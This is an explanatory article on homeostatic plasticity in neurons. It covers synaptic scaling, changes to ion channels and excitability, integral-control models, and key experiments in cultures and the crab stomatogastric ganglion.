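# Homeostatic plasticity: how neurons regulate their own activity, and whether it matters for mind and experience

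## What does it mean for a neuron to regulate its own activity?

Homeostatic plasticity is a lasting change in a neuron's synapses or ion channels that pushes its activity back toward a target after a disturbance. The term "homeostatic" comes from physiology, where the usual example is body temperature. A mammal stays near 37°C in cold and heat because shivering and sweating counteract the change. Neurons regulate their firing rate in a similar way. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, describe a classic experiment with cultured neurons that normally fire at, for example, 5 Hz (five times a second). When a change in the chemistry of the dish shifts their firing rate, the neurons return to their normal rate over the next 24 hours.

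The natural description, "the neuron regulates its own activity," combines several claims, and separating them requires some physiology and a little control theory.

### Spikes, synapses and the energy bill

Every neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, called the membrane potential. When the cell is quiet, this is roughly −70 millivolts, with the inside negative. Ion channels are proteins that form pores through the membrane and let particular charged atoms, such as sodium or potassium, pass. Many of them open or close depending on the voltage. If input raises the membrane potential past a threshold, sodium channels open, sodium flows in, and the voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts, which is called a spike, or action potential. Potassium then flows out and brings the voltage back down within a millisecond or two.

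The spike travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. There it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter that opens channels in the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses push the receiving cell toward its own spike threshold and inhibitory synapses push it away, with stronger synapses having a larger effect. A neuron's average firing rate is the number of spikes it fires over a long period divided by the length of that period. A neuron that fires 18,000 spikes in an hour has an average rate of 5 Hz, even if it was silent for half of that hour.

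Spiking takes energy because the sodium that enters the cell has to be pumped out again, and the pump uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, for every three sodium ions. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* estimates the energy used per spike by a model cell 69 micrometres across. Changing its membrane voltage by 100 millivolts takes at least 94 million sodium ions. The estimate multiplies that by four because potassium channels open at the same time and part of the sodium current is wasted, divides by three for the pump, and multiplies by four again because the axon uses about three quarters of the energy. The result is about 500 million ATP molecules per spike. The allowance for waste is probably too high, because measurements discussed in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* put sodium entry only 25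 per cent above the minimum, which would lower the figure to about 160 million. According to *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, at an average of 4 Hz, pumping out the ions that enter through synapses takes about half of the energy, compared with 22 per cent for spikes and 20 per cent for the resting potential.

A neuron that fires too much is wasteful, and one that hardly fires takes up resources while contributing little. Miller and Cannon (2018), in *Combined mechanisms of neural firing rate homeostasis*, add that a neuron near its maximum rate, or near zero, barely responds to changes in its input, so it passes on little information. Regulating firing therefore differs from regulating body temperature. A body does best at a constant temperature, but a neuron with a constant firing rate would be useless because variation in the rate carries the signal, so only the average rate needs to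 stay in range.

### Why learning would run away

Hebbian plasticity, the strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together, is the leading account of how brains store associations. On its own it is unstable, as a simple example shows. Suppose a neuron's firing rate equals its input's firing rate times the strength of the synapse. If the input fires at 10 Hz and the strength is 0.5, the neuron fires at 5 Hz. Suppose also that each episode of joint activity adds 0.002 × input rate × output rate to the strength.

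In the first step the synapse gains 0.002 × 10 × 5 = 0.1, so its strength rises to 0.6 and the neuron fires at 6 Hz. In the second step, with the same input, the synapse gains 0.002 × 10 × 6 = 0.12, which raises its strength to 0.72 and the firing rate to 7.2 Hz. Every step multiplies the rate by 1.2. The neuron fires at 31 Hz after ten steps and 192 Hz after twenty, and only a physical limit will stop the increase. Zenke and Gerstner compare the process to the shriek of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker.

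A rising firing rate also strengthens unrelated synapses. Turrigiano (2008) points out in *The Self-Tuning Neuron* that a neuron that fires more also fires more often at the same time as inputs that had nothing to do with the original association. Under the same rule, an unrelated input at 2 Hz gains 0.02 per step while the neuron fires at 5 Hz, and 0.12 per step once the neuron fires at 30 Hz. Eventually all the synapses are strong, and their strengths no longer record which inputs were associated.

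When a neuron fires too much, synaptic scaling weakens all of its excitatory synapses together, preserving their relative strengths. Textbook accounts often present this as the brake on Hebbian learning, but it is probably too slow for that role. Zenke and Gerstner review simulations of a network that starts out quiet and follows a learning rule that matches laboratory data, with a brake that depends on a running average of firing. Activity runs away if the average takes longer than seconds to minutes to register a change, and synaptic scaling takes hours. They allow that this limit could be wrong by a factor of five or ten, though hardly by a hundred. They conclude that faster processes must prevent runaway activity, while slow ones fine-tune the circuit.

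### Set point, sensor, error, effector

Control engineers use four terms to describe a self-regulating system. The set point is the value to which the regulated variable returns, here an average firing rate. A sensor measures how far the variable has strayed from the set point. The error is the set point minus the actual value, and an effector is whatever changes to shrink the error.

The leading candidate for the sensor's signal in neurons is calcium inside the cell. As O'Leary, Williams and colleagues explain in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation*, calcium enters through voltage-dependent channels when the neuron is active, and buffering in the cell smooths out the fluctuations, so the calcium level follows average activity. The effectors include the excitatory synapses and the ion channels that determine how readily the neuron fires for a given input.

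*Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* (2023) describes a neuron as regulating its firing rate by adjusting its synapses or channels. These change so that the firing rate can stay steady. A neuron whose synapses and channels never changed would be a poor example of homeostasis, since its firing would follow every lasting change in its input.

### A controller with numbers in it

The neuron in the earlier example had an input of 10 Hz and a synaptic strength, or gain, of 0.5. With Hebbian learning switched off and a set point of 5 Hz, it fires at its set point. If the input then halves permanently to 5 Hz, the firing rate drops to 2.5 Hz and the error is 2.5 Hz.

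Suppose that every four hours the cell adds the current error to a running total, and that its gain is always 0.5 plus 0.1 times that total. (These are round numbers for the arithmetic, not measurements.)

| Hours since the input halved | Running total of error | Gain | Firing rate (Hz) | Error left (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.88 | 4.38 | 0.63 |
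| 12 | 4.38 | 0.94 | 4.69 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 4.92 | 0.99 | 4.96 | 0.04 |

The error halves at each step and approaches zero. The running total levels off at 5, which holds the gain at 1.0, double its old value and exactly enough to compensate for the halved input. Engineers call this integral control, because the correction depends on the error summed over time. Miller and Cannon write it as τ dg/dt = r_goal − r, where g is the gain, r the firing rate, r_goal the set point and τ a constant that makes the process slow. Whatever caused the input to fall, the gain can stop changing only when r equals r_goal.

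Proportional control is the simpler alternative, in which the correction depends only on the current error. If the gain is 0.5 plus 0.2 times the error, the neuron with halved input settles at 3.75 Hz. The error there is 1.25, so the gain is 0.75, and 0.75 × 5 gives 3.75 again. If the correction is nine times stronger, the neuron settles at 4.75 Hz. It never reaches 5 Hz, because that would require doubling the gain with a constant correction of 0.5, and the correction falls to zero when the error does. Proportional control in general can reduce the effect of a steady disturbance but cannot cancel it, as *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* explains for growing tissues.

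Integral control can overshoot if it corrects too quickly. With a multiplier of 0.5 instead of 0.1 in the first example, the first correction raises the neuron's firing rate from 2.5 to 8.75 Hz, and the next one silences it. Correcting slowly also preserves the signal. In Miller and Cannon's account, the firing rate responds to input within about 10 milliseconds, while the gain needs at least tens of minutes to change noticeably, so the correction adjusts the long-run average without removing quick fluctuations.

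O'Leary and colleagues propose a way that a cell could keep a running total of its past calcium error. The cell produces a molecule faster when calcium is high, but the molecule breaks down at a fixed rate because the enzymes responsible are already at full capacity. The amount of the molecule tracks the accumulated difference between production and breakdown, and it holds steady at only one calcium level. If breakdown sped up as the molecule accumulated, the total would decay and part of the error would return. This is a model, and a return to the old firing rate doesn't prove that real neurons work this way. The review *Wherefore Art Thou, Homeo(stasis)?* also considers on-off control, in which a fixed response starts when activity crosses a threshold and stops at the set point. Miller and Cannon's simulated neurons also recover under a version of this.

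### Stable, regulated, self-regulated

A stable firing rate is not enough to show that a neuron regulates its own activity. Suppose a neuron averages 5 Hz on Monday and 5 Hz on Friday. A long enough recording of the same cell can show that its activity is stable, but the rate may have stayed the same because nothing disturbed the neuron that week.

A neuron's activity is regulated if something opposes disturbances to it. The supporting evidence is firing rate homeostasis, in which average firing returns to its earlier level while the disturbance continues. Turrigiano describes cultures in which a drug blocks part of the inhibition. Firing rises, then returns to its earlier level over many hours. The disturbance must still be present, because firing would follow the same curve if the drug simply wore off. A good check is to remove the disturbance afterwards. In the worked example, the gain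 has climbed to 1.0, so restoring the full input should make the neuron fire at 10 Hz, twice its set point. Cortical cultures do become hyperactive when experimenters lift a long block on their activity.

Self-regulation is the stronger claim that each neuron measures and corrects its own activity. A network's activity can recover without this. If two neurons firing at 5 Hz end up at 2 Hz and 8 Hz, their average is restored, but neither is back at its original rate. Alternatively, neurons and glia (the brain's supporting cells) might release a substance in response to the activity around them, and every cell might follow that shared signal. Turrigiano objected that the standard experiments cannot separate these possibilities, because bathing a whole culture in a drug or depriving an animal of sight changes the activity of every neuron at once.

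Disturbing one neuron while leaving its neighbours alone can show whether it responds to its own activity or to the network's. Turrigiano discusses two such experiments. In 2002, Burrone and colleagues gave individual hippocampal neurons an extra potassium channel that held their membrane potential down. The neurons' firing fell, then recovered although the channel was still there. In 2008, Ibata and colleagues applied tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels, to the cell body alone, so that the neuron stopped spiking while its inputs continued. Receptors for the transmitter glutamate then built up at synapses throughout its dendrites, the branches that receive input, much as they do when the drug silences the entire network. The potassium channel affects the dendrites as well as the cell body, so Burrone's experiment doesn't establish what the cell was responding to. Ibata's experiment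 ties the response to the cell's own spikes, but it can't show firing returning to its set point, because the drug prevents spiking.

Self-regulating cells can be enough to keep a whole network steady, at least in simulations. In those of O'Leary and colleagues, a small rhythm-generating circuit assembles and stabilises itself although each cell follows only its own rule. The review *Network homeostasis* argues that real networks also depend on coordination between cells. *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity* (Lu, Diaz-Pier and colleagues, 2025) cites rodent studies in which activity recovered within days, in some cases in single neurons and in others only across populations. Where the disturbance reached the whole circuit, even a single neuron's recovery is more direct evidence that its activity is regulated than that the neuron regulates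 itself.

### From Bernard to the 1990s

The French physiologist Claude Bernard gave the idea its first modern form in the nineteenth century, when he described an internal environment that the body keeps steady. Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in the 1920s for the mechanisms that hold an organism's steady states within narrow limits. Engineers had meanwhile invented integral control to steer ships, as *DOPA Homeostasis by Dopamine* notes, and cybernetics later covered both machines and organisms in one theory. James Hardy introduced the term "set point" to physiology in the 1950s, according to *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility*.

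In 1993 LeMasson and colleagues published model neurons that adjusted their own ion channels using calcium as the measure of activity. Gina Turrigiano, then a postdoctoral researcher, was growing isolated neurons in a dish and found that they regained their rhythmic firing without input from their original circuit. BrainFacts' *Stable Yet Plastic* recounts that this looked to her a lot like a model of self-regulation that a colleague in the laboratory was studying. The resemblance led to an experiment showing that real neurons adjust their electrical properties to maintain a firing pattern. The report of synaptic scaling in cortical cultures followed in 1998.

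If a single neuron regulates its activity to keep it near a target, philosophers can ask whether neural signals are partly about the cell's own upkeep, and whether regulating itself gives a system goals of its own. They can also ask whether the same regulation would bring an artificial network any closer to having experience. This last question divides computational functionalists, who think that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness whatever the material, from biological naturalists, who think that consciousness depends on properties of living systems.

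## How does a neuron rescale all its synapses?

Excitatory synaptic strength is the best studied of the properties a neuron adjusts to keep its average firing near its set point. This adjustment, called synaptic scaling, strengthens the synapses when the neuron fires too little and weakens them when it fires too much.

Researchers measure this rescaling by recording miniature currents, or mEPSCs. An axon terminal occasionally releases a single packet of transmitter even when no spike arrives, and the receiving neuron responds with one of these small currents, typically 10 to 20 picoamperes (pA, trillionths of an ampere). The size of the current depends mostly on how many receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, sit opposite the terminal. How often the currents occur depends on the number of synapses and on how readily the terminals release their packets.

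### Silenced and overexcited cultures

Turrigiano's group reported synaptic scaling in 1998, in cultures of neurons from rodent visual cortex. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons in these cultures form connections and fire without outside input. The group silenced some cultures for two days with tetrodotoxin, a sodium channel blocker, and found that the miniature currents had grown, with no change in their time course. They treated other cultures with bicuculline, which blocks receptors for GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter. Firing rose at first, but over 48 hours the miniature currents shrank and firing returned close to its normal rate, with the drug still present. The neurons' response to glutamate had changed, so at least part of the adjustment was on the receiving side of the synapse.

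Tetrodotoxin prevents spikes, so firing can recover only in the overexcited cultures. Their synapses shrank while firing recovered, but this doesn't prove that the shrinking caused the recovery, because inhibitory synapses and ion channels can also change over the same two days.

In *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* (2015), Fong, Newman and colleagues silenced rat cortical cultures for 24 hours, and the average miniature current rose 47 per cent, from 12.8 to 18.8 pA. Zenke and Gerstner give 0.78 as an example of a scaling factor, which would reduce the original 12.8 pA average to about 10 pA.

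### Why multiply?

The 1998 data suggested that each synapse had changed in proportion to its initial strength. Suppose a neuron has three synapses of 10, 20 and 40 pA, and the differences between them record what it has learned. To raise its firing, the cell could multiply each strength by 1.5, which gives 15, 30 and 60 pA and leaves the strongest synapse four times as strong as the weakest. If it instead added 10 pA to each, the synapses would be at 20, 30 and 50 pA, and the strongest would be only 2.5 times as strong as the weakest. After five additions they would be at 60, 70 and 90 pA, and the neuron would hardly distinguish between its inputs.

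If memories are stored in the relative strengths of a neuron's synapses, and the neuron multiplies all of those strengths by the same factor, it could correct its activity any number of times without losing the memories.

Gonzalez-Islas, Sabra and colleagues (2024), in *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, dispute the second assumption. They ranked the miniature currents from treated and untreated cultures by size, then divided each treated value by the untreated value of the same rank. The ratio rose from about 1.2 for small currents to 1.5 for large ones, whereas a single factor would give the same ratio at every rank. Some of the data came from Fong's experiments, where the original analysis had found that a single factor fitted well.

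The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Suppose, for illustration, that each synapse's new strength is 1.6 times its old strength minus 4 pA. The three synapses then go from 10, 20 and 40 pA to 12, 28 and 60 pA. A plot of new against old strengths is a straight line, yet the weakest synapse has grown by a factor of 1.2 and the strongest by 1.5. The synapses keep the same order of strength, but the strongest is now five times as strong as the weakest instead of four.

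There is also evidence for a common factor. Venkatesan, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Scaling of Synaptic Molecules within Functional Zones of an Excitatory Synapse*, labelled synaptic proteins in hippocampal cultures and found that several structural proteins scaled multiplicatively on both sides of the synapse. But these methods all compare populations of synapses in different dishes rather than following one synapse over time, so they can't show whether the synapse that was strongest before treatment is still strongest after it.

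### From calcium to receptors

Turrigiano proposes this sequence for upward scaling. When a neuron fires less, less calcium enters its cell body. This reduces the activity of CaMKIV, a calcium-dependent enzyme found mainly in the nucleus, and so changes which genes the cell transcribes. Over the following hours, synapses throughout the dendrites accumulate more AMPA receptors, the glutamate receptors that carry most of the excitatory current. Each packet of transmitter then opens more receptor channels and produces a larger current.

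Experiments support several links in this chain. Ibata and colleagues found that blocking calcium channels at the cell body alone was enough to start scaling. Scaling failed when the cell could not transcribe genes, even in the first four hours. *Convergence and divergence of molecular mechanisms in Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity* (Feighan, Thakare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a disabling version of CaMKIV imitated upward scaling and a permanently active version imitated downward scaling. The steps between the nucleus and the synapse are less clear. Turrigiano's 2008 diagram had an unidentified "scaling factor" here, and Feighan and colleagues still list the downstream effects of CaMKIV as a question for future research.

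AMPA receptors constantly move into and out of synapses, so a neuron can raise their number there by delivering more or removing fewer. The protein Arc helps pull them back inside the cell. When a neuron is silenced, its Arc level falls, which leaves more receptors at the surface. Neurons without Arc already have large miniature currents and don't scale up further. Neurons that make too much Arc don't scale up either.

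A silenced neuron also attaches a phosphate group to a particular site on GluA2, one of the receptor's components, which strengthens GluA2's bond with a protein that helps bring receptors to the synapse. Neurons from mice with a mutation at that site don't scale up, although Hebbian strengthening and weakening are normal in these animals. Scaling shares much of its other machinery with Hebbian plasticity, but this result is good evidence that the two are separate processes.

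Substances outside the cell, such as the growth factor BDNF, also affect scaling. Active excitatory neurons release BDNF, which restrains upward scaling in cortical cultures. Adding it to silenced cultures prevents scaling, and removing it from active cultures makes synapses scale up as if the neurons were silent. In hippocampal cultures, however, added BDNF makes miniature currents larger, so it can't be a general restraint on upward scaling.

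The other substance, tumour necrosis factor alpha (TNF-α), is a signalling protein best known from the immune system. Normal neurons do not scale up after two days of silence if they are grown on glia that cannot make TNF-α, but neurons that cannot make it scale normally when grown on normal glia. According to Feighan and colleagues, later work identified astrocytes as the glial cells responsible. TNF-α takes about 48 hours to build up in a silenced culture, but scaling begins within a few hours, so Turrigiano suggests that TNF-α may maintain the change without starting it.

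Downward scaling uses partly different machinery from upward scaling. It still works when experimenters block BDNF or TNF-α signalling, and in neurons without Arc. It requires Homer1a, a protein that neurons make during prolonged overactivity. Homer1a activates another class of glutamate receptor, which leads the cell to remove AMPA receptors. Because their machinery differs, upward and downward scaling could also have different thresholds, in which case scaling would keep activity within a range rather than at one exact value.

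### The fly compensates on the other side

At the junction between a fly's motor neuron and its muscle, the transmitting neuron makes the correction. If a mutation or toxin impairs the muscle's glutamate receptors, each packet of transmitter has less effect, and the neuron compensates by releasing more packets per spike. Suppose a spike normally releases 40 packets, each of which changes the muscle's voltage by 1 millivolt. If a toxin halves the effect of each packet, the neuron has to release 80 packets to produce the same 40 millivolts. This compensation takes about ten minutes after a toxin. Some signal must travel backwards from the muscle to the neuron, because the neuron is correcting a fault in the muscle.

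Synaptic scaling also differs in that it is thought to restore a neuron's own firing, whereas the fly's motor neuron restores another cell's response and can do so without changing its own firing rate.

Mammalian neurons can also compensate on the transmitting side. *How voltage-gated calcium channels gate forms of homeostatic synaptic plasticity* draws a parallel between the fly junction and synapses in the mammalian brain, where a similar family of calcium channels controls such changes. Turrigiano reports that silence changes only the receiving side in cortical cultures less than three weeks old, but that in older cultures it also increases the number of synapses and the chance that a spike will release a packet.

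When Burrone and colleagues quieted hippocampal neurons with an extra potassium channel, the neurons compensated. Their miniature currents became more frequent but not larger.

### Spikes or transmitter?

Burrone's result is hard to reconcile with the proposed chain of events. The neurons fired less, so they should have added receptors, and their miniature currents should have grown.

Fong and colleagues directly tested whether lost spikes trigger the rescaling. The usual drugs each reduce both spiking and synaptic transmission. Tetrodotoxin stops spikes and therefore the transmitter release they cause, while CNQX blocks AMPA receptors and therefore much of the input that makes neurons spike. In Fong's cultures, tetrodotoxin abolished almost all spiking, while CNQX left 46 per cent of it. If lost spikes were the trigger, tetrodotoxin should have had the larger effect, but miniature currents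 grew by 47 per cent with tetrodotoxin and 43 per cent with CNQX. Across individual cultures, they found no correlation between the loss of firing and the growth of the currents.

They then restored the spikes without restoring the transmission. The neurons in these cultures carried a light-sensitive channel, and electrodes under the dish measured the culture's firing every 10 milliseconds. Using integral control, a computer triggered a flash of blue light whenever the accumulated error showed that firing had fallen short of its earlier rate. The flashes held firing at its normal rate for 24 hours while CNQX blocked the AMPA receptors. They also produced calcium signals in the cell bodies much like the normal ones. The synapses still scaled up as much as they did without the light.

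In another experiment, Fong and colleagues blocked all spikes with tetrodotoxin but added cyclothiazide, which enlarges the remaining AMPA currents. The synapses scaled up less than with tetrodotoxin alone. The researchers conclude that the loss of transmission triggers upward scaling, and that the loss of spiking matters only because it reduces transmission.

If so, each synapse might be responding to its own loss of input. The whole neuron would appear to scale only because a drug in the dish reaches every synapse at once. Scaling would then keep individual synapses effective instead of holding the neuron's firing at a set point. This would also weaken the argument about memory, because a process that returned each synapse to its earlier strength would erase the changes made by learning.

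Ibata's experiment suggests the opposite, since receptors accumulated even though the neuron's inputs continued. Blocking transmission at a small group of synapses also failed to strengthen them. Fong and colleagues can't fully explain the disagreement, but they point out that Ibata's group measured fluorescent receptors within the first few hours, while their own group measured currents after a day. They also acknowledge that CNQX reaches glia as well as neurons, so the receptors that matter might be on the glia. Their light kept the culture's total firing steady, but individual neurons may not have fired at their earlier rates.

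The evidence that a neuron responds to its own activity is better for downward scaling. Fong and colleagues cite a study that used light to make individual neurons fire more, after which their miniature currents shrank. *Postsynaptic Depolarization Scales Quantal Amplitude in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* describes cultures in which extra potassium held the membrane potential between −62 and −36 millivolts for 48 hours. Miniature currents shrank more the further the potential rose. This happened even with the main transmitter receptors blocked and did not require spikes, so a change in voltage was enough to cause it.

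Inhibitory synapses may be better candidates for controlling firing. Weakening them makes a neuron fire more, so they should weaken when firing falls. Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues repeated the main experiments in mouse cultures and measured the miniature currents at inhibitory synapses onto excitatory neurons. The table compares their results with Fong's.

| 24-hour treatment | Spikes | AMPA transmission | Excitatory miniature currents (Fong) | Inhibitory miniature currents (Gonzalez-Islas) |
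|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrodotoxin | None | Spontaneous packets only | Up 47% | Down by about half |
| CNQX | Reduced | Blocked | Up 43% | Down by about half |
| CNQX and light | Restored | Blocked | Up as much as with CNQX alone | No change |
| Tetrodotoxin and cyclothiazide | None | Partly restored | Up, but less than with tetrodotoxin alone | Down by about 40% |

The inhibitory synapses changed strength in response to spiking, and restoring transmission did not affect them. They also scaled by nearly the same factor, as the original theory of excitatory scaling required. When bicuculline blocked the GABA receptors and firing tended to rise, the inhibitory currents grew by about half.

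One weakness of this comparison is that Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues used half of Fong's dose of CNQX. At that dose, the excitatory synapses in their mouse cultures didn't scale at all, for reasons they could not determine. They also cite an experiment in which quieting a single hippocampal neuron did not weaken its inhibitory synapses. The signal may therefore have to come from many neurons at once, in which case the network would be regulating these synapses rather than the individual cell.

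A single sensor for firing rate doesn't explain these results well. Somatic calcium can't be the only trigger for upward scaling, because the synapses scaled up even when Fong used light to restore the calcium signals. Some scaling starts locally. According to *Nano-Organization at the Synapse*, reducing the part of miniature currents that flows through NMDA receptors, another type of glutamate receptor, triggers upward scaling through protein production in the dendrites. The cell probably has several sensors, some for its own voltage or calcium and others for the input at its synapses.

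The response also depends on the strength of the disturbance. Lu and colleagues treated slices of mouse hippocampus with an AMPA receptor blocker for three days and counted dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses. A low dose increased the number of spines, as expected from homeostasis, but a dose that blocked nearly all transmission reduced it. Most scaling experiments use near-total blockades, which rarely occur in a healthy brain.

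### The problem of speed

Whatever triggers it, scaling takes hours to days, which is probably too slow to stop Hebbian learning from running away.

Zenke and Gerstner's limit of seconds to minutes is based on simulations in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector* (Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner, 2013). The simulated network had 25,000 neurons, each of which adjusted its own plasticity using a running average of its firing. The researchers lengthened the averaging time in one-second steps and ran the network for up to 24 simulated hours. Beyond a critical averaging time, activity grew uncontrollably in less than an hour. The researchers found a similar limit when they replaced this form of control with synaptic scaling.

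A simpler model shows why delay is harmful. In Oja's rule, a classic learning rule, the strength w of a synapse changes at the rate

dw/dt = η(xy − wy²),

where x is the input rate, y the output rate and η the speed of learning. The term xy is Hebbian growth. The term wy² weakens the synapse, and it increases faster than the growth term as the neuron fires more. If x is 1 and y equals w, the rate of change is η(w − w³). A synapse of strength 0.5 grows, a synapse of strength 2 shrinks, and both end up at 1.

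The weakening term could depend on a running average of y instead of its present value. Zenke and Gerstner show that firing still settles smoothly if the averaging time is a tenth of the learning time, 1/η. If the averaging time is twice the learning time, firing repeatedly overshoots and undershoots its target, because the correction responds to an earlier state of the neuron. In more realistic networks, the same delay can lead to runaway activity.

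Making scaling faster would create another problem. Zenke and Gerstner consider a mechanism that returns firing to a single set point in about two seconds. The neuron could still respond to a stimulus lasting half a second, but the mechanism would suppress its response to one lasting more than five seconds and could also erase what the neuron had learned. They propose instead that fast processes act only when firing leaves an allowed range. At high rates, bursts of firing would weaken synapses, including those that had not been active. At low rates, the arrival of transmitter at a synapse would alone strengthen it. Experiments have found this fast weakening, but the strengthening is hypothetical.

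The limit depends on how fast the neurons normally fire. In the 2013 model, it varies inversely with the fourth power of the background rate, so halving the rate makes the limit sixteen times longer, at least in the range where the theory matched the simulations. The simulated neurons fired at about 3 Hz, which Zenke and Gerstner call comparatively high. At half that rate, a limit of two minutes would become about half an hour, which is still too short for scaling.

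A more serious objection is that these models keep Hebbian plasticity running all the time. *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* points out that the brain regulates plasticity closely. In 2013, Zenke and colleagues concluded that the brain needs either an unknown fast stabiliser or a signal that can quickly switch plasticity on and off. With such a signal, scaling alone could be enough to maintain stability, provided that episodes of learning were short and separated by hours.

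## How does a neuron adjust its own excitability?

A neuron that fires too little can strengthen its synapses. It can also change its ion channels to raise its intrinsic excitability, which is how readily it fires for a given input. Researchers measure excitability by injecting a steady current through an electrode, which bypasses the synapses, and counting the spikes. A plot of firing rate against current is the neuron's input-output curve.

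### Channels and the curve

A neuron with more sodium channels needs less current to fire. Having fewer potassium channels usually also makes a neuron easier to excite, though it needs some of them to end each spike. Like sodium channels, calcium channels let positive charge in, and many act slowly enough to sustain a burst, a rapid group of spikes followed by a pause.

Suppose a neuron starts firing at 45 pA and gains 1 Hz for every 5 pA above that. Inputs between 45 and 145 pA then produce rates from 0 to 20 Hz. If every input falls by 15 pA, the weakest inputs no longer make the neuron fire, so its firing rate can't distinguish between them. Lowering the threshold to 30 pA restores the original range of rates. If the inputs instead shrink to between 45 and 95 pA, the neuron never exceeds 10 Hz, and doubling the slope restores the range. *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* distinguishes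 between these two corrections but notes that experiments have not yet established whether neurons make them separately.

In 1999, Desai and colleagues, working with Turrigiano, silenced cultured cortical neurons for two days and then measured how they fired in response to injected current. The neurons had a lower spike threshold and fired faster for the same current. Their sodium currents had grown by about 33 per cent and a persistent potassium current had shrunk by about 37 per cent, while their calcium currents and a briefer potassium current had not changed. When the group put the sodium and potassium changes into a model neuron, the current needed to make it fire fell from 45 to 30 pA, so these two changes were probably enough to explain the increased excitability.

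Changes in excitability and synaptic scaling can add together. In the example above, an input of 40 pA produces no spikes. If scaling raises the input to 60 pA, the neuron fires at 3 Hz. If the curve also shifts to start at 30 pA, the neuron fires at 6 Hz. An experimenter who measured only the synapses would miss half of the correction.

A neuron can also adjust its excitability by moving or lengthening its axon initial segment, a short stretch of axon near the cell body that is packed with sodium channels and where spikes usually begin. In 2010, Grubb and Burrone raised the membrane potential of cultured hippocampal neurons for two days by adding potassium. The segment moved away from the cell body, and the neurons then needed more current to fire. In the same year, Kuba and colleagues removed the input from the ear to auditory neurons in young chicks. The segment grew longer, with more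 sodium channels, and the neurons became easier to excite. Lengthening the segment adds inward current where the spike starts. The effect of moving it varies between neurons because current from the cell body weakens on the way to a distant segment, but a distant segment also loses less of its own current to the cell body.

### The crab's stomach rhythm

Much of the theory of how neurons regulate their ion channels comes from studies of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons (26 in the crab *Cancer borealis*) that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn about once a second. Researchers can identify the same neurons in every animal, and the ganglion survives for days or weeks in a dish.

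In the 1990s, Turrigiano grew lobster neurons in isolation. At first they barely responded to current. After about three days they fired in bursts, and their inward currents had grown while their outward currents had shrunk. Turrigiano and colleagues then gave some of these neurons repeated pulses of negative current. After an hour the neurons responded to steady current with an even train of spikes instead of bursts, and after another hour without pulses they burst again. Because each cell was isolated, signals from other neurons could not have caused the change.

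It is less clear whether the whole circuit recovers. In the animal, a single nerve supplies the ganglion with neuromodulators, substances that alter how neurons and synapses respond. Cutting that nerve slows or stops the rhythm. *Network stability from activity-dependent regulation of neuronal conductances* (1999) concluded that the crab circuit can produce its rhythm in two ways, one that requires neuromodulators and one that relies on electrical properties the neurons develop after losing them.

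Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, disputed the recovery. In 115 preparations, cutting or blocking the nerve slowed the rhythm from an average of 1.2 to 0.52 Hz within half an hour, but stopped it in only nine. Most of the 19 preparations they recorded continuously for six days stayed slow, and the neurons' relative timing was still altered. More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023), in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness*, found that the timing recovered almost fully within a day and also became less sensitive to temperature again. The speed recovered much less. At 12°C the rhythm fell from 1.27 to 0.36 Hz and was only 0.48 Hz after 24 hours.

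Deterioration in the dish probably explains part of the remaining shortfall, since preparations with an intact nerve also slowed over the day, from 1.34 to 0.92 Hz. Preparations with a cut nerve went from 28 to 52 per cent of the speed of intact ones of the same age. Animals also differ a great deal. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* examined 141 preparations and found that about 30 per cent of the recordings after the cut fell outside the regular rhythm. The circuit can partly recover, but the isolated neurons are better evidence that cells regulate their own channels.

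### A rule for making channels

In LeMasson's 1993 model, the calcium level determined the amount of each type of ion channel, so each level allowed only one mix of channels. In real neurons of the same type, the mix varies widely.

Liu and colleagues removed this restriction in *A model neuron with activity-dependent conductances regulated by multiple calcium sensors* (1998). They pointed out that steady firing and bursting can produce the same average calcium level, so they gave their model three sensors that responded to calcium entry at different speeds. The model adjusted seven types of channel. It reached the intended bursting pattern from about 90 per cent of random starting points. In half of the failures its channels kept cycling, and in the other half they increased without limit.

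O'Leary and colleagues returned to a single sensor in 2014 and based their rule on how cells make proteins. A cell copies a channel's gene into messenger RNA and uses the RNA to build the channel. In simplified form, the rule for channel type i is

τᵢ dmᵢ/dt = C_target − C

τ_g dgᵢ/dt = mᵢ − gᵢ

where C is the calcium level, mᵢ the amount of messenger RNA and gᵢ the conductance, which measures how easily current flows through all the channels of that type. The constants τᵢ and τ_g set the speed of each process. While calcium is below its target, the RNA accumulates, and the conductance follows it. Both stop changing only when calcium reaches the target, so this is integral control.

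Suppose the target is 10 units and calcium stays at 6 for an hour, then at 8 for the next. If τ is 1 hour for the sodium channel, its RNA gains 4 units and then 2, for a total of 6. If τ is 2 hours for a potassium channel, its RNA gains 2 units and then 1, for a total of 3. A cell whose membrane leaks more current might need a larger correction and end up with 10 and 5. The two cells contain different amounts of both channels, but in the same 2:1 ratio. This ratio determines much of how a neuron fires, so O'Leary and colleagues could produce five distinct types of neuron from one model by changing the τ values and the calcium target.

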